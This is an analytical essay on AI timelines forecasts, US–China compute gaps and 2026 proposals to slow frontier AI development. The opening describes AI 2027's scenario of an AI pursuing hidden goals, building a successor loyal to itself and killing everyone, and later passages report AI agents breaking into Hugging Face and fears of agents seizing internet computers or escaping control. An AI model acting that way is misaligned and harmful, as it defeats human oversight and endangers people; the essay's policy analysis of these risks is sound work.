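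AI 2027 has two endings. In autumn 2027 the leading American company, called OpenBrain, finds signs that its best system is pursuing its own goals, while a Chinese project is only months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the system, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and the successor eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops using the system and builds others that are easier to monitor. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of the computing power of its trailing American rivals, which keeps the United States ahead while OpenBrain does this work.

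The endings of AI 2027 diverge at a single choice. This is a better design for judging a decision than Anthropic's pair of scenarios for 2028, in which the policies and nearly everything else change together. The slowdown ending still generously assumes that a few months of extra work make the technology safe and that OpenBrain has that much time.

Readers have taken different lessons from AI 2027. Vice President Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he didn't know and raised a concern about Chinese-controlled AI, which opponents of a pause have repeated since. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant to warn about losing control of AI, but the Chinese rival a few months behind is just as prominent in their scenario.

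### Where the Chinese lag comes from

In the story, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and it expects little change through 2027. That is a fivefold gap, but the paper treats the gap between each country's largest project as more important. It assumes that the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent of the world's computing power, and that Beijing merges most of China's AI work into one project with 10 percent. The gap between the leading projects is then only 1.5 to 2 times.

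The AI Futures Project does not use a formula to turn this ratio into months. The rough arithmetic used earlier for Anthropic's paper gives a lag of 2 to 3.5 months. The story's lag is a little longer, perhaps because China's weaker models also slow its research.

The merger matters much more than the national totals. Without it, the largest Chinese project might have only 1 percent of the world's compute, roughly the share that *Why America Wins* gives DeepSeek. The gap would then be 15 to 20 times, which by the same arithmetic means a lag of 13 to 15 months. The authors included the merger because they judged it plausible, although no trend pointed to one.

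AI 2027 calls its assumptions conservative because they include continued poor enforcement of American chip controls and almost no mergers among American companies. These assumptions are conservative for predicting whether the United States will stay ahead. But they favor the story's argument about racing, because they keep the rival close enough to frighten OpenBrain.

China's share of world compute is also uncertain, partly because it depends on the unit. Dean's estimate of 12 to 14 percent refers to processing power. Europe 2031, a later scenario project that drew heavily on Dean's work for its own projections, puts China at about 5 percent by that measure and 11.5 percent by the electricity its chips use. Its two figures differ because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. If the true share of processing power is 5 percent, even a complete merger would leave the Chinese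 project a quarter to a third the size of the American leader, and the lag would be about 5.5 to 7 months.

The AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI does not start rapidly improving itself until the 2030s, because by then China may be making many more of its own chips. Any error in the forecast of when AI takes over programming therefore also affects the forecast of which country will be ahead.

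### The timeline model

The milestone in that forecast is the "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 copies for every human engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

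Their first method extends a trend measured by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic then had to choose how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need and how fast the horizon would grow. Both thought the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave a probability of 45 to 50 percent to a steady doubling time and 40 to 45 percent to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

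The table shows the effect of those choices alone, before the model accounts for AI helping its own developers. A year here means 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date with steady doubling | Date with accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

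On the accelerating curve, AI needs only eight more months to handle tasks 80 times as long. Critics attacked the curve because its doubling times, which are 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, never add up to more than 45 months. The curve therefore has AI reaching any horizon, even a million years, before the end of 2028. AI would reach it by the same date if it had started at one second instead of 15 minutes, so choosing this curve nearly determines the forecast.

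Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons to expect acceleration. METR's doubling time was about 7 months over 2019–2025 but 3.5 months since 2024, though they acknowledged that the recent figure rested on few data points. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. These reasons support some acceleration but not 10 percent in particular, and the first version of the model did not allow for any uncertainty about that number.

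Lifland trusted the second method more. It starts from the date when AI beats nearly all human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, and adds time for what RE-Bench leaves out, such as handling huge codebases or working without automatic feedback. A curve fitted to past scores put the starting date in 2026, but the forecasters replaced this with their own ranges, and Lifland's ran to 2031. They then estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Their median estimates add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. For learning to work without feedback, Jurkovic allowed 3 months, which he described as "mostly an intuitive guess", and FutureSearch allowed 18.

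The three parties used the same framework and reached medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032. After considering factors outside the model, such as geopolitics, they settled on 2028, 2030 and 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters warn that working inside a framework makes it hard to consider every factor. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects to the method itself, because in the past people have kept discovering new gaps after AI closed the ones they had listed. The authors reply that it was clearer in advance that solving earlier tests would fall far short of superhuman coding. The distinction is fair, but it relies on the intuition the critic doubts.

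In May 2025, after suggestions from a critic named Peter Johnson, Lifland corrected the model, changing how it handled diminishing returns to research, among other things. The median from the first method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median from the second from December 2028 to March 2030. In December 2025 the team also disclosed a programming mistake. The model was supposed to gradually increase the speed-up that researchers get from AI, but in the team's example, the code made the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder 3.06 instead of 1.87. The mistake had shifted the median by about nine months.

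AI 2027's main reply to its critics is that no purely empirical forecast is available, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. A disclaimer added in December 2025 says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". That reliance is probably necessary, and publishing the parameters let other people find the mistakes. But the disclaimer came eight months after publication. Until then, a reader could easily have believed that thousands of simulations had produced the forecast date, when the simulations mostly showed what followed from a few people's guesses.

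The date in the title is also easy to misread, because 2027 was among the most likely individual years in all the models, but Lifland's median was 2030. AI cannot arrive much earlier than now but could arrive decades later, so the distribution has a long tail and the most likely year comes before the median. Writing a story about the most likely year is reasonable, as long as policymakers don't plan as if that year had a better than even chance.

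### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July, and a fuller update from the AI Futures Project in mid-2026 gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

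| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company reaches $18 billion in annual revenue in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| Other American companies are 3–9 months behind the leader in late 2025 | They were 0–2 months behind |
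| China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | It was about seven months behind on an index of many tests |
| China starts merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | There was no sign of it |
| In 2026 the leading company can protect itself from major criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI could |

The overall percentage depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives an average of 75 percent, while averaging by category, which the authors prefer, gives about 65 percent. For METR's time horizons, the choice of baseline matters even more. Progress almost exactly matched a typical run of the 2025 model, but it was only two-thirds of the pace shown in a widely shared graph from the team that contained an error.

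Even so, *AI 2027*'s record is good for such a specific story. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many people's forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of forecasters for 2025, which had mixed results. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88 percent when the actual figure was 81 percent, and underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

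At least one event in AI 2027 happened earlier than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain withholds a model with dangerous hacking skills in January 2027. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Two of the errors affect the story's lessons about racing. OpenBrain can slow down partly because it starts well ahead of its American rivals. Real companies are within two months of each other, so a real developer would have no such margin unless the government stepped in, as it does in the story.

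The other error was Dean's projection that the leading company would finish a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's models that year used less than a fortieth of that. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had yet done a training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Total computing power grew roughly as Dean expected, so developers presumably used much of it for experiments and for running models. Capabilities came fairly close to the story's schedule without the enormous training runs it had described. This makes it harder to infer China's position from the size of its largest cluster.

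The authors first moved their forecast dates later, then earlier. In 2026 they were forecasting a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The mid-2026 update uses a simpler method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, a gain of 100 percent. He expected this gain to double every five months and equated the automated coder with a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 1,900 percent. Getting there takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which means spring 2028. If the current gain were only 4 percent, which he treats as a rough lower limit, it would take 44 months. Estimates of the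 current gain range from METR's experiment, which found 4 to 20 percent, to an Anthropic staff survey that averaged a fourfold speed-up.

Two other methods, based on revenue and on time horizons, gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took the agreement as some reason for confidence. The agreement adds only a little, because the same three people chose the parameters for all three methods. They admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They also now say that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so if governments or companies decide to slow down, missing those dates will not show that the forecast was wrong.

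### Rhodium's two policies

Rhodium's study, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, is much narrower. It projects one ratio, the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese companies, under two American policies. It does not forecast when AI will have transformative effects.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, but only through the big American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on smuggling and renting and revoke the licences to sell H200 chips to China. Rhodium models each policy twice, once assuming that China greatly expands its own chip production and once assuming only weak growth.

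| US policy | Gap in 2027 | China's own chip output | Gap in 2030 | Chinese compute for every 100 units in the US, 2030 | Rough lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | Strong growth | 3x | 33 | 5 months |
| Transactional | 7x | Weak growth | 5x | 20 | 8 months |
| Strict | 12x | Strong growth | 5x | 20 | 8 months |
| Strict | 12x | Weak growth | 17x | 6 | 14 months |

The last two columns are simple calculations from Rhodium's ratios. The lead is calculated as before, assuming that today's rates of progress last until 2030.

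In 2027 the gap depends mostly on policy. Strict enforcement doubles it from six times to twelve, because China cannot quickly replace the chips it loses. By 2030 China's factories have had time to respond, and the gap under strict enforcement either grows to 17 times or shrinks to 5. American policy is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from China's own chip output, which Rhodium Group calls the "dominant variable" towards the end of the period.

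The fifth column helps to explain why. Strong growth in chip output adds nearly the same amount of Chinese compute under both policies, about 14 units under the strict one and about 13 under the transactional one. It changes the ratio much more under the strict policy because China then has so little other compute. For the same reason, American policy still matters a great deal in 2030 if Chinese output is weak, when the gap is 17 times with strict enforcement and 5 times without it. If output is strong, the gap is 5 times with strict enforcement and 3 times without it, a difference of about three months of lead.

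A fivefold gap appears twice in the table, once where controls are strict and China's factories do well, and once where controls are loose and the factories do poorly. Someone who measured that gap in 2030 could not tell from the number alone which had happened, so both sides of the export debate could claim to have been right.

Rhodium varies American policy separately from China's response, which avoids a weakness of Anthropic's scenarios. But the four results are not equally likely, and the two inputs may be connected. Critics of the controls, such as Jensen Huang, expect tighter controls to speed up China's chipmaking. If they are right, strict enforcement would make strong growth more likely, and the 17-fold gap would be the least likely of the four results. The connection may be weak, though, because Beijing has been reluctant to admit the H200s.

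Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome may be a "muddled path" between the two policies, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the White House keeps changing whose advice it takes. The figures therefore give a range. An advocate who quotes only the 17 is assuming years of strict enforcement and disappointing performance by Chinese chipmakers, while the 3 depends on the opposite assumptions.

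### What detail does to probability

Rhodium's projection depends on a few inputs, while *AI 2027* depends on dozens of events. A story made of many likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If ten independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). With 20 such steps, it is about 1 percent.

Real events are seldom independent. If AI can automate programming, it is more likely to be able to automate the rest of AI research soon, and spies are more likely to try to steal it. Each step should therefore be given its probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. If that is 95 percent for each of ten steps, the whole scenario has about a 60 percent chance. It is a mistake to dismiss a scenario just because it has many steps, but someone who defends one should be able to explain why each step makes the next so likely.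 People more often overestimate a scenario's probability, because vivid details make a story more believable even though they make it less probable.

The probability of a whole scenario also differs from the probability of its ending. A failed step matters only as far as the conclusions depend on it. *AI 2027* is already false as written, since China did not merge its AI projects in mid-2026. That hardly changes the chance that AI automates programming by 2028, which does not require a merger in China. It matters much more to the prediction that China will stay within six months of the leader, because the merger was a large part of the reason for that prediction.

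A scenario is useful for this kind of checking even when nobody believes all of it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had to write down dates, which meant making predictions that could turn out wrong, and they used the errors to adjust their forecasts. Putting the parts together also revealed connections that separate forecasts would have missed, such as how slower AI progress favours China.

A scenario can also help governments see what to look for. Export controls limit how many chips China has, but they do not stop Beijing from pooling them. If Beijing ordered Chinese companies to combine their chips, the country's largest project could grow several times over within a year without changing any measure of the national compute gap.

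## Proposals to slow down while keeping a lead, July to December 2026

If American developers are months ahead of Chinese ones, they could use some of those months to make their systems safer. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading companies began to call for this, and the White House persuaded companies to accept outside auditors. Most of the proposals pair slower development in the United States with tight chip controls on China, because their supporters think a country can risk slowing down only while it is ahead.

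### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

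The US government could already hold back individual models, though doing so does not slow the research inside every company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained the letter by saying that no company could risk slowing down alone. The remedy depends on whether this is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is, a promise to slow down needs penalties to enforce it. If it is a trust dilemma, like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, reliable information about the other companies might be enough.

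By September, some of the companies' leaders wanted to slow down soon. Jakob Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

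Amodei thinks that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models are worth studying, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
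2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, partly because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not want the industry to regulate itself. He also observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A coordinated slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead, though that would not explain why its competitors liked the idea.

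### How much waiting a lead can pay for

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow more than that, China pulls ahead. Amodei expects Chinese developers to take the alignment risks that American ones are trying to avoid. If the Chinese systems worked anyway, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily. So he wants Washington to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. On this view, chip controls lengthen the lead, which gives democracies more time to work on safety.

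Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, the most that one November forecast expected from the new rule on remote access, and they agree to stop improving their models for three months at a time while they work on safety. If Chinese developers continue at their usual pace, each pause shortens the lead by three months, and after three pauses the lead is gone.

But Chinese developers also copy American models and methods. If half their progress depends on copying, and American developers produce nothing new to copy, a three-month wait brings them only a month and a half closer. The same lead then allows six waits.

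| Effect of waiting on the rival | Lead used per three-month wait | Waits until the rival draws level | Waits if the leader keeps three months in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 3 | 2 |
| Its pace halves | 1.5 months | 6 | 4 |

The last column matters because a country that spends its whole lead ends up in the close race that Anthropic's *2028* paper warned about.

Amodei's plan depends heavily on which row is right. Six waits add up to 18 months, within the year or two he hopes for, but three add up to only nine. *America First* even asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

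The six-wait result is probably too generous, because a follower nine months behind may still have a lot of older American work to copy. It could continue at full speed during the first few waits and slow down only when it had nearly caught up. To get the full benefit, American developers would have to keep their existing work secret as well as pause new work.

Chip controls can add to the time available for slowing down, but only a little at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times as much compute with a lead of one to two years. The rough arithmetic used earlier gives a similar range, and implies that doubling the compute gap adds about three and a half months if both countries' compute keeps growing. Strict enforcement, which nearly doubles the gap in 2027 in Rhodium's projection, would therefore allow roughly one more wait.

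American developers also have to slow down together, since the leading ones are within about two months of each other. Without some version of Amodei's second step, no company can safely use the national lead to slow down.

### Asking China for cooperation while holding it back

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a state newspaper, then gathered three Chinese researchers to criticise the essay, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). One of them, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei accepts that a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead.

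Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported Chinese experts' view that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had just rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge. Amodei wanted to slow down but keep that edge. He had supported chip controls well before he wanted to slow down. After DeepSeek released R1, he wrote that the company's releases made the controls "even more existentially important" (quoted by ChinaTalk).

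Supporters reply that rivals can compete over power and still cooperate against a danger they share. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, but in 1972 the two superpowers still agreed to limit their missiles. China would also suffer if an AI system escaped human control, so it has reason to want safety talks whatever it thinks of the chip controls.

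Events in September partly support this reply. President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, days after Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). He and President Trump agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

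American chip controls did not stop China from talking to the United States about AI. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun by 11 November. On 16 November, Washington extended the controls to remote access.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to exchange views and report incidents, which requires them to give up very little. An incident channel could let one government warn the other that an AI system had escaped, or explain that an attack was not deliberate. Neither government has announced a limit on how fast it or its companies may develop AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the summit short on breakthroughs and contrasted Xi's insistence on human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity.

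A limit on speed would be a much bigger request, and China's objection is stronger here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks China to help slow frontier AI development while Washington keeps "holding the line on export controls". China would then be agreeing to stay behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get limits that bind both countries.

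In Amodei's plan, chip controls preserve the lead that gives democracies time to work on safety. They could also serve as a bargaining tool, but only if Washington would ease them, or hold back tighter ones, in return for a deal. The two uses conflict, because easing the controls shortens the lead. A deal that both sides could verify would reduce the need for a lead, but *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a reason to keep some of it, because a leader has more time to respond if the follower cheats.

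### The Accord and the waiting period

On 29 September, four days after the summit, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Amodei welcomed the Accord as similar to his first step. The Accord may make companies easier to check, but it sets no limit on the pace of development, so auditors cannot slow companies down.

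Amodei proposed a speed limit in his second essay, on 30 November. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. The wait would slow recursive self-improvement, but companies could still sell the new model or use it for safety research.

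Amodei's essay partly fills the gap in Anthropic's *2028* paper, which did not ask the government for any safety rules. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. He still supports tighter chip controls and backs three bills on them.

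Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment and is delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The table gives median estimates of how much time these measures would gain, from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

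| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The second milestone moves further because companies have to wait again with each improved model. The estimates are generous because Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models.

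In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, which he considers slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay and start the run with better methods. If better methods now account for most progress, as Jared Kaplan says, delaying a training run will do little unless research slows too.

A law with these effects would delay the United States by two months, so a nine-month lead would shrink to seven even if China kept its usual pace. But the lead would survive because the delay is so short. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so he considers a deal with China probably necessary.

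Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The plans differ mainly because Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, whereas Lifland doubts that another year or two would be enough. Lifland's plan would also use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree.

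### A lead that looks like a closing window

Both plans assume that an American lead gives everyone more time, but Beijing could see that lead as a reason to act quickly. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. When one country tries to make itself safer, a rival may feel less safe and respond, which can leave both worse off. Robert Jervis, who wrote a classic account of it in 1978, thought it was worst when countries could not tell defensive measures from offensive ones. American officials may see chip controls as a way to gain time for alignment research. Chinese officials cannot be sure that Washington will use the time for that, and they know that the lead could also have military uses.

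Bauschard worries that an overwhelming American lead would look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the American effort. Waiting would seem worse to them than acting, because they would expect to be weaker later. A growing lead makes that reasoning more persuasive, even though it also gives American developers more time for testing.

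James Fearon gives a reason to think the window would not really close. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a country far ahead in AI could not rely on destroying a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, partly because it could never test the plan under real conditions. The rival could also hide its weapons, use decoys or find other ways to deliver them. China would keep its deterrent, so falling behind in AI would not leave it defenceless. The argument also applies to the United States, which weakens Amodei's claim that China could dominate democracies.

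Leaders may not believe this, however. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that a country might attack because it fears a breakthrough, even if the breakthrough would never have disarmed it. He lists reassuring the rival through openness or shared technology as one way to prevent such an attack. Tighter chip controls make it harder to offer reassurance by sharing technology.

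Sarah Kreps also draws on the security dilemma to argue that slowing down could prolong the dangerous period in which governments misjudge each other's AI. She argues that a fast race could shorten it, as long as governments can observe each other's progress. She compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in code and data.

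Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and rivals whose simulations gave similar answers would be less likely to misread each other. She acknowledges that such systems could make mistakes and that leaders could trust them too much. She proposes testing them early and agreeing on what to do when they fail.

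Her case also depends on timing. Writing in 2025, she expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, and a slowdown of a year or two would add little to that. If AGI is only a few years away, the slowdown would matter more, but the uncertain period would be much shorter overall.

Her argument seems to depend more on visibility than on speed. Two countries that could observe each other's progress might be safer even if both went slowly, while a fast, secret race would have the dangers she describes. Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide some visibility, but more to American companies' critics and regulators than to Beijing.

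### Negotiating from strength in 1946

Anthropic's *2028* paper claims that talks with China would go best if the United States were far ahead. In 1946 the United States had an even stronger position, because it was the only country with atomic bombs. That June its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect member countries. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs after the system was in place.

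The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, and Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out controls. Moscow also objected to the inspections and to losing its veto. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

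The four-year American monopoly on the bomb therefore did not secure agreed rules. It may even have made agreement harder, since the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections while only the United States had the bomb. The two countries agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 and missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal. This suggests that rivals accept limits more readily when neither is far ahead. But one failed negotiation is weak evidence, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb and might have rejected any plan. The Cuban missile crisis also made both sides keener on agreements.

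A deal on AI is more likely than a deal on nuclear weapons was in 1946, for several reasons. The Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb, whereas pacing would let both countries keep developing AI. China also has more to fear from its AI systems than Stalin had from his bombs, since a bomb does not pursue goals of its own. Finally, the United States can offer a continuing supply of advanced chips, which Chinese developers want. In 1946 the main American advantage was knowledge, and Soviet spies had already obtained much of it.

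Checking compliance would be harder than in 1946. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain that nuclear technology has visible facilities and fairly narrow uses, while civilian and military AI are often the same. Inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to know what a system was for. Counting chips in large data centres would be easier, but it would not show what Chinese or American companies were doing with them. The Soviet Union refused inspections even of mines and factories, so an AI agreement that put foreign inspectors inside Chinese companies could fail for the same reason, however large the American lead was.

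## How to judge advocacy on both sides

Much of the argument for keeping a lead over China comes from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. Much of the argument for selling chips to China comes from Nvidia, which makes them. Few readers can check either side's estimates for themselves, and most members of Congress can't either. But anyone can ask six questions about a piece of advocacy:

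1. Does the author keep description, forecast and recommendation apart? Good evidence for one can make the others look better supported than they are. Court records can show that smugglers sent chips to China, but not how far ahead American models would be if the smugglers had failed.
2. What observation would count against the claim? If the author would accept none, events cannot support the claim either.
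3. How did the author's earlier forecasts fare? Everyone gets some wrong. Errors that all lean the same way are more informative, because they suggest how to correct the next forecast.
4. Who gains if governments take the advice? The answer shows which statements most need an independent check.
5. Which alternatives does the author leave out? Almost any policy looks good beside a single disastrous alternative.
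6. What does it cost to follow the advice if it is wrong? A government can act on thin evidence if it can easily change course later.

Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls and Nvidia's case against them need this treatment. So does the argument of two law professors, Arbel and Tokson, that the AI race with China is not real.

### What the advocates stand to gain

Tighter controls would weaken competitors that sell their models for far less than Anthropic does, and a law against distillation would protect its main product. Anthropic also uses Nvidia's hardware, so keeping chips out of China could give it a steadier supply, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) points out. According to Karpf, in September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a potential $30 trillion market. He believes Dario Amodei's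 worries about AI are genuine, but thinks every part of Amodei's plan to slow it down would benefit Anthropic.

Jensen Huang described Nvidia's interest himself at a trade show in Taipei in May 2025. According to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*, he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He guessed the market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. The ban on the H20 had also made Nvidia write off billions of dollars' worth of chips. Huang also had a longer-term reason to want access to China. He estimated that half of the world's AI researchers were there, and he wanted them to keep building on Nvidia's technology.

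Nvidia lobbied hard for these sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met privately with Republicans from the Senate Banking Committee in early December 2025. President Trump approved sales of the H200 the same month. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the administration negotiated a 25 percent share of the revenue. The government therefore stood to make money from approving sales whose security risk it had to weigh.

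Arbel and Tokson have no obvious commercial stake, but academics have reputations to protect. Jeffrey Ding, who also criticises Anthropic, has written a book arguing that technologies like AI spread slowly, and the book would look bad if AI spread fast. In ChinAI he says that many of the people best able to criticise Anthropic's *2028* paper now work for the company or hope to. If he is right, the lack of published criticism is weak evidence that the paper is sound.

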